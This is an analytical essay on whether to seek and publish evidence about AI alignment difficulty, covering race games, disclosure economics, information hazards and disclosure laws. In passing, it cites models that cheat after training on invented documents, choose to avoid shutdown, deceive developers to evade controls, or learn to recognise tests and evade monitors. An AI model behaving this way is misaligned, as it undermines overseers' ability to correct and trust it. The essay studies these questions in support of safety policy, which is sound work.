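Safety researchers and their funders have the clearest reason to learn how hard alignment is, because their main choice is how to spend their own effort. Suppose a funder must choose between research on overseeing models and research on theory, and the right choice produces 10 units of useful work while the wrong one produces 2. If each is equally likely to be right, the funder gets 6 units on average by choosing without knowing which is right, and 10 by finding out first. The theorem about free information applies almost directly here. Some researchers may still avoid evidence that their own line of work is hopeless, because confidence keeps them motivated, but they would then spend years on the wrong problem. However, findings rarely stay in the laboratory, and one that reaches a developer can affect a race.

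Members of the public can do less than anyone else with knowledge of how hard alignment is, and not knowing spares them some worry. But they can't prevent companies and governments from finding out, so if the public didn't know, only insiders would. Public ignorance also wouldn't hold anyone to a pause. Voters matter mainly because they can press for rules, and if alignment turned out to be easy, they would be right to press for fewer.

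The best candidates for chosen ignorance are rivals who are close to signing an agreement. If both race, a side with a chance *q* of winning can expect

$$10(1-p)(2q-1)-90p.$$

At the average *p* of 20%, this is negative even for a side that is certain to win, so both sides prefer a binding pause. If they first learn that *p* is 2%, a side that puts its chance of winning above about 59% will prefer to race and refuse to sign. The flood forecast ruined the two farmers' contract in the same way. Evenly matched sides will sign even after learning that *p* is 2%, because a binding pause is still worth 1.8 more to each than a race. So rivals have a reason to put off learning *p* only when one of them thinks it is ahead, and only until they have signed.

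### Committing before learning

Signing a pause agreement first is better than staying ignorant, because the rivals can then find out how hard alignment is without losing the agreement. In case (a), a binding pause removes each side's loss of 0.9. The agreement needs enforcement mainly if the news is good. After bad news, a side that breaks the pause can expect −28, so it has no reason to break it. After good news it can expect 8, which is most of the prize for winning, so only a penalty larger than 8 will stop it.

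An unconditional pause would also give up the gain from finding out in case (c), where an aligned AI brings both sides a shared benefit of 5 and finding out was worth 1.55 to each. The rivals could instead agree to build if the evidence shows that *p* is low and to pause otherwise. That would keep the 1.55, but the same agreement in case (a) would bring back the loss of 0.9. Before they sign, the rivals therefore have to judge how far the benefits of AI would spread beyond whoever builds it.

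They also need a test that neither side can manipulate. If the test wrongly rates alignment as easy in more than about one in ten cases where it is hard, the conditional agreement in case (c) is worse than pausing regardless of the result. Both sides would want an "easy" result once they had spent money preparing to build, so they would do better to choose the test, and the people who run it, when they sign the agreement.

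AI companies already make conditional commitments of this sort, though each makes them alone. Under an if-then safety policy, a developer names a dangerous capability in advance and promises particular safeguards if its models reach it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

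The two-rival game supports the change if the rival is sure to keep racing. A side that pauses alone gives up $10(1-p)$, or 6.2 when *p* is 38%, and doesn't stop the rival from losing control. A developer with a long lead can pause without giving up its place, so tying the promise to a lead makes some sense. A promise that a company would break under pressure also misleads anyone who plans around it. A developer that must stop when it finds danger has a reason to avoid finding it, so a milder policy may produce more honest tests.

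The argument against the change is that a commitment is most useful if it still binds its maker when they want to drop it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when a firm credibly promises to. A firm that will pause only if it is well ahead gives a close rival no such promise to respond to. If two leading firms adopted the same clause and were level, both would carry on, even if each was willing to stop if the other did. Competitors who are close together also have the most to gain from cutting safety, according to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. The company also judges its own lead, and does so when it has the most to lose by stopping. The climate model shows a related problem, since the countries that joined first and adjusted afterwards did worst of all.

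A reciprocal promise would meet most objections on both sides. A developer could promise to pause once named competitors agree to the same terms and outside evaluators confirm that they have stopped. The developer gives up nothing while the others race, so competition is no reason to withdraw the promise. In a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to pause if the others do, it would be enough for everyone to make this promise. In his September essay, Amodei asked for industry-wide coordination of this kind, though he did not propose these terms. His company had given up its own pledge seven months earlier.

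Good news turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which reciprocity alone would not sustain cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend designing the treaty so that no country gains by cheating. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so each country wanted to join as long as it expected the others to. The MARPOL treaty on oil pollution set technical standards for tankers, which became more useful to each country as more countries adopted them. Governments could similarly deny advanced chips or access to their markets to any developer that leaves an AI agreement. That would work only if the developer lost more than the 8 that a side could expect from racing alone.

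## Should findings about alignment difficulty be published?

A developer that has studied its models and concluded that alignment is hard must decide whom to tell. It has reasons to keep quiet, because customers, investors and regulators might react badly. Economists have studied the same decision among sellers who know their product has a flaw, and their best-known result is that, in theory, keeping quiet does not help the seller.

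### Why silence should give a company away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this result in 1981. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Each can choose whether to show an employer a transcript. Suppose only students above 3.8 do. The employer assumes the others average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by showing a transcript. The remaining students then average 2.45, so everyone above that shows a transcript. This continues until only the weakest student has nothing to gain, and the employer treats anyone who stays silent as the weakest.

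By the same logic, a developer with excellent alignment results will publish them, and one with fairly good results will publish so that nobody assumes its results are worse. A developer that publishes nothing will look as if it has the worst results. According to *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986), most theories of the time implied that full disclosure was best whenever companies could make credible announcements.

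In practice, companies often say nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the business. Dye's answer, as Smith explains it, is that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has the information. A manager who has none cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear to have none.

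Suppose a test rates how well aligned a model is from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Outsiders know there is a chance *u* that the developer never ran it. A developer that did run it publishes only scores above a cutoff *T*. At the cutoff, publishing and staying silent must look equally good, so *T* must equal the average score that outsiders expect from a silent developer. Dye's model then gives

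$$u(50-T)=(1-u)\,\frac{T^2}{200}.$$

| Chance that the developer never ran the test | Scores it hides if it did |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 10% | Below 24 |
| 50% | Below 41 |
| 90% | Below 49 |

Hiding bad news is easiest when few developers run tests. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only four of 13 companies evaluated risks before releasing a model and reported the results at release. Outsiders can't tell whether the other nine found something bad, found nothing, or never looked. The index suggests that companies have a motive for this gap, since results about capabilities help sell a model, while results about risks could bring lawsuits.

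One remedy is to tell outsiders that a test took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses reviews in which outside evaluators work inside a company with the same access as its employees. It describes a possible exit clause that would let the company block the findings, while the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the review. In Dye's model, announcing the review reduces *u* to zero, and readers should take blocked findings as bad news. Charnock and colleagues worry that readers might instead take a company's participation as evidence that its practices are adequate.

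Other markets give some support to that worry. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that sellers who disclose selectively, bury unfavourable facts or add needless complexity often get away with it. With nutrition labels, for example, makers of healthier foods tend to disclose voluntarily and makers of less healthy foods often don't. Mandatory labels change what people buy, which they would not do if shoppers already treated a missing label as a bad sign.

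Penalties for withholding information can also reduce disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a 2017 model by Dye in which sellers who hide information must compensate buyers who overpaid, and larger damages can lead sellers to disclose less. One likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a seller who discloses nothing. The same could happen if an AI company had to compensate its business customers, but not if the harm were a loss of control too severe for anyone to compensate.

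### Companies may also hide good news

Smith notes that a company's disclosures also depend on whether its good news is good for its competitors too. If a developer finds that its own safety method works, publishing the result impresses investors and may discourage rivals. A leading developer that finds alignment is easy for everyone may prefer to keep quiet, because publishing could attract new competitors. In one model Smith describes, a monopolist discloses everything when a competitor would probably enter the market anyway, but may hide good news when that news would determine whether the competitor enters.

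By the same reasoning, a leading developer has a motive to publish bad news that applies to all developers, because it could scare off newcomers or lead to rules that only large companies can easily meet. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that a silent developer is hiding something alarming, or that an alarming announcement goes against the interests of the company making it. But a motive doesn't make a finding false, and readers who can check the evidence can judge the finding without guessing at the motive.

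### Separating the harms of publication

Even an actor that cares more about how AI turns out than about its share price has to consider what effects publishing might have. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists more than two dozen ways true information can cause harm, and several apply to findings about alignment.

| Bostrom's term | Meaning | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Unveiling hazard | Cooperation depends on people not knowing how they will fare | Good news ends a pause between rivals |
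| Norm hazard | Cooperation depends on what people expect of each other | News that one developer has cut its precautions leads others to do the same |
| Competitiveness hazard | A competitor becomes stronger | A rival copies a safety method that also makes models more useful |
| Attention hazard | Discussion points people to a dangerous idea, even one already in print | A paper makes a way of evading monitors better known |
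| Information system hazard | A computer system behaves worse because of its inputs | Models learn from accounts of misaligned AI |
| Embarrassment hazard | People fear for their reputations | Staff stop putting their doubts in writing |

Different hazards call for different responses. Bostrom's examples of the unveiling hazard include insurance contracts, like the two farmers', and two players who cooperate because neither knows which round will be their last. An agreement signed before the information comes out can protect this kind of cooperation. An attention hazard calls for care over the details of a finding, and an embarrassment hazard calls for care over what else gets published. Bostrom cites a study that found dissent in US Federal Reserve monetary policy meetings declined after the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts. So a developer could publish its test results while keeping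 its internal arguments about them private.

Published details can also provoke rivals or help attackers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that competitors could start to race if a company reports a sudden rise in the computing power it gives to AI systems doing its research. It also warns that describing specific safeguards and how the developer tested them could expose weaknesses to attackers. A developer could usually leave out these details and still publish the conclusion of a finding.

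Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but a finding may also be mistaken, and withholding the evidence makes the mistake harder to catch.

### Does publishing safety research speed up AI?

Conjecture, an AI safety company, argues in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that researchers who fear a catastrophe should be very reluctant to publish anything that makes AI more capable. Its main example is RLHF, which helped make chatbots successful products. Christiano had argued that RLHF mattered little to AI's progress at the time, that others would have developed it anyway, and that safety research contributes only a small share of overall progress. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would leave people underestimating AI for longer, so that change would come later but more abruptly.

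Conjecture replied that an early gain in a fast-growing field has large effects later, and that if every safety researcher reasoned as Christiano did, their small contributions would add up. It also pointed to chain-of-thought prompting, in which users ask a model to reason step by step. The technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of hobbyists, and developers began training models to reason this way only after it was widely known.

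The argument from growth is weaker than it looks. If capability doubles every four months, a discovery that makes models 10% more capable brings every later milestone forward by about 17 days. The time gained stays the same even as the gap in capability grows. A discovery shortens the time available for alignment by much more only if it speeds up later progress. This does not refute Conjecture's other points, since many small gains can add up to months, and some discoveries, perhaps including RLHF, bring in money that pays for faster progress.

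Evidence about how hard alignment is should usually advance capabilities less than a new method does. A competitor can build little from a demonstration that oversight fails in a certain way. Publishing good news is riskier, because convincingly demonstrating that a method works will often require describing it. A developer can publish how it tested a model and keep the training method secret, but then other researchers cannot repeat the work.

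### Accounts of misaligned AI in training data

Language models learn from internet text, including research about deceptive AI. Some researchers worry that a model trained on many descriptions of misbehaving AI will expect an AI to misbehave, and act accordingly. Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025. In January of that year, researchers at Anthropic reported that models trained on invented documents about AI cheating became more likely to cheat, although further training like that used for commercial products removed the most serious behaviour.

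Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from ordinary web text, and a second from web text with most writing about AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model questions that described a situation and offered two actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it, and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. They based some questions on articles and podcasts, and wrote the invented documents to match those. They based the rest on textbooks, and none of the invented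 documents matched them.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions from articles | Misaligned choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra accounts of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra accounts of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The accounts of misaligned AI had a small effect that did not carry over to the textbook questions. After the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away, though they found that other ways of adding such accounts caused a lasting increase in misalignment. The good examples had a much larger and lasting effect. After the further training, and with an instruction to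 be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The experiment is only weak evidence against publishing bad news about alignment. It did not isolate the effect of research papers, because the filter also removed stories about evil machines and took out about 9% of the main training text. Each article question had nearly 2,800 invented documents, far more than researchers would write about any real finding. Choosing between two described actions also differs from acting unprompted.

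Developers can also deal with the problem more easily than researchers can, since they choose the training text. They can leave out papers about misalignment or add accounts of AI behaving well, and adding such accounts worked better in this experiment. Researchers can help by putting a unique string of characters in their documents so that developers can find and exclude them, though this only works if developers search for the string. Marking documents this way matters most for detailed descriptions of how tests work, which could help a future model recognise the tests.

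### Publishing bad news and withholding good news

In the two-rival game, good news about alignment can start a race, but bad news can only stop one. Good news is also more useful to capabilities researchers. A research institute that wants to prevent a catastrophe might therefore publish evidence that alignment is hard and withhold evidence that it is easy.

If an institute publishes only findings that alignment is hard, people can treat its silence as evidence that alignment is easy. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that if it is hard, the institute discovers and publishes this 60% of the time. In 100 cases, alignment would be easy and the institute silent in 50, hard and the finding published in 30, and hard but the institute silent in 20. The institute is silent in 70 cases, and alignment is easy in 50 of them, so anyone who knows the policy and hears nothing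 should be about 71% confident that alignment is easy. Silence becomes stronger evidence as the institute gets better at discovering that alignment is hard. At a rate of 90%, silence would make it about 91% likely that alignment is easy.

The table applies this to case (a), where *p* is 2% or 38% and rivals pause if they don't know which. The last column shows what would happen if the institute found and published good news at the same rate as bad.

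| Chance of finding and publishing a "hard" result | Average *p* after silence | What rivals do after silence | Payoff to each side, bad news only | Payoff to each side, both kinds of news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.3% | Pause | 0 | −0.5 |
| 75% | 9.2% | Race | −5.2 | −0.7 |
| 90% | 5.3% | Race | −2.6 | −0.8 |

At a detection rate of 60%, the policy barely works. Silence lowers the average *p* from 20% to 12.3%, so each side needs to be 79% confident that the other will pause, up from 44%. Above a rate of about 71%, silence leads rivals to race, even when alignment is hard and the institute missed the evidence. In those cases, each loses 34.2. Publishing both kinds of news avoids this, because rivals then learn nothing from silence and keep pausing.

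In case (b), where the rivals are already racing, publishing only bad news is worth 3.8 to each side at the 60% rate, the same as publishing everything. This is the strongest argument for the policy, because AI developers in 2026 were also racing.

But the policy also makes bad news weaker evidence. Suppose a test gives a warning 60% of the time if alignment is hard and 20% of the time if it is easy. One warning from one test should raise a reader's confidence that alignment is hard from 50% to 75%. If the institute runs ten independent tests and reports only that at least one gave a warning, that result is almost certain if alignment is hard and 89% likely if it is easy. The reader's confidence should rise to only about 53%. Governments that later learn about the policy will have reason to distrust everything the institute has published.

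The institute may also fail to keep quiet, like the adviser in the games by Mattsson and colleagues, because researchers who find that a method works can win funding and recognition by saying so. It could instead announce each test before running it, as medical researchers register trials, and publish whatever the test shows. Readers could then count the tests as well as the warnings, and would suspect concealment if the institute didn't publish the result of a registered test.

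### Delay, limited sharing and private research

Delaying publication is useful when someone will use the time. Security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public, so that the maker can fix it, as OpenAI did with a flaw in Brotli. A general finding about alignment rarely has a quick fix. The closest equivalent is delaying publication until rivals sign an agreement.

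Delaying publication also works only while the result stays secret. If 50 people know a result and each has a 1% chance of letting it slip in any month, the chance that it gets out is about 40% within a month and 95% within six. The physicists' report on igniting the atmosphere stayed classified for decades, but they worked within a wartime military project. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression can backfire, since an adversary who discovers the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable.

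Sharing a finding only with a government can prompt action on bad news without showing attackers how to defeat a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could report serious, unresolved concerns to a government body in a largely unredacted form. Good news is riskier to share this way because the government may itself be in a race, and in the two-rival game, knowledge held by only one rival leaves the other worse off.

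Sharing a finding only with rival developers avoids that imbalance, but it has the same effect on their race as full publication, and outsiders can't check the finding. This kind of sharing makes more sense for safety methods than for conclusions about difficulty. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that when the losers of a race can also cause a disaster, policymakers should give the leaders reasons not to cut corners, for example by sharing safety knowledge with them.

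In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that the institute would keep most of its results private unless staff specifically decided to release them. He worried that some results might speed up dangerous AI, and thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to stop and judge whether an idea was safe to share. He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to recruit and get outside feedback.

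At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that this research had largely failed, since neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI later turned mainly to public argument and policy. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, because researchers who publish also fail at hard problems. But it did keep outsiders from learning much from the failure. A failed attempt by able researchers is evidence of how hard alignment is, but people who cannot see what the researchers tried cannot tell whether the approach, the team or the problem was at fault. Secrecy can also hamper colleagues. Jessica Taylor, who left MIRI in 2017, before the announcement, recalled in a 2021 essay that researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on.

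### What openness adds

The main argument for openness is that an agreement to slow down needs common knowledge of the danger. Suppose alignment is hard, with *p* at 38%, and both sides in the two-rival game have privately found this out. Each thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other knows, and expects a rival who doesn't know to believe alignment is easy and race. At this *p*, a side should pause only if it is at least 18% confident that the other will. Both therefore race, at an expected payoff of −34.2 each, even though both know alignment is hard. A joint announcement would let them pause, but no amount of private research would.

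Openness also improves the evidence by letting outside researchers catch mistakes. The single planner's unreliable test was worth −3 when it rated half of the hard cases as easy. If outside researchers catch 60% of those mistakes, the test rates only 20% of hard cases as easy and is worth 1.2. Outside checking matters most for findings that alignment is easy, where mistakes do the most harm.

Outside checking works only if outsiders can report unwelcome results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers and found that none committed to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Charnock and colleagues note that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, their agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information except a description of the investigation's scope and terms.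 Since then, Amodei has proposed letting companies redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues recommend the same rule, along with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a statement of whether each redaction affects the conclusions. They also warn that developers may arrange one-off reviews mainly when they expect to do well, which is another reason for continuous review.

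Secrecy also gives power to those who decide what others may know. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people in secretive organisations rise through their access to secrets and so come to see publication as a threat. Bostrom leaves open whether society should be more selective about the knowledge it pursues. But he suggests that the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness may be an information hazard, because convenient exceptions could weaken the norm of reporting truthfully. A safety institute that published only alarming results would be making such an exception.

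The case for withholding findings is strongest for particular details, such as a training recipe that would make models more capable or a working method of evading monitors. It is much weaker for the conclusion itself and for enough evidence to test it. A developer with a good result might still reasonably delay publishing until a nearly finished agreement is signed, if the developer has promised to publish on a fixed date whatever happens.

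### What the law requires

Several laws now require developers to disclose some of this information. As of December 2026, the one most directly in force in the United States is California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and information that would threaten security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

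SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports are not public, but the office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The law protects some employees who report serious dangers and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

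New York's RAISE Act is similar after amendments, but gives developers only 72 hours to report safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they are following the law, according to Charnock and colleagues.

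In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The code requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model and to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test their models. The public gets less information than the regulator, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks.

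These rules partly solve the problem Dye identified. Once the law requires an assessment, outsiders know that a company has results, and a vague summary looks suspicious. But the rules mostly apply to particular models and incidents, while the most important evidence about alignment difficulty may come from small experiments or theory. A developer that showed in a small model why its current methods would eventually fail would probably have no direct duty to publish that result. In California, it still could not mislead the public about the catastrophic risks of the models it sells.
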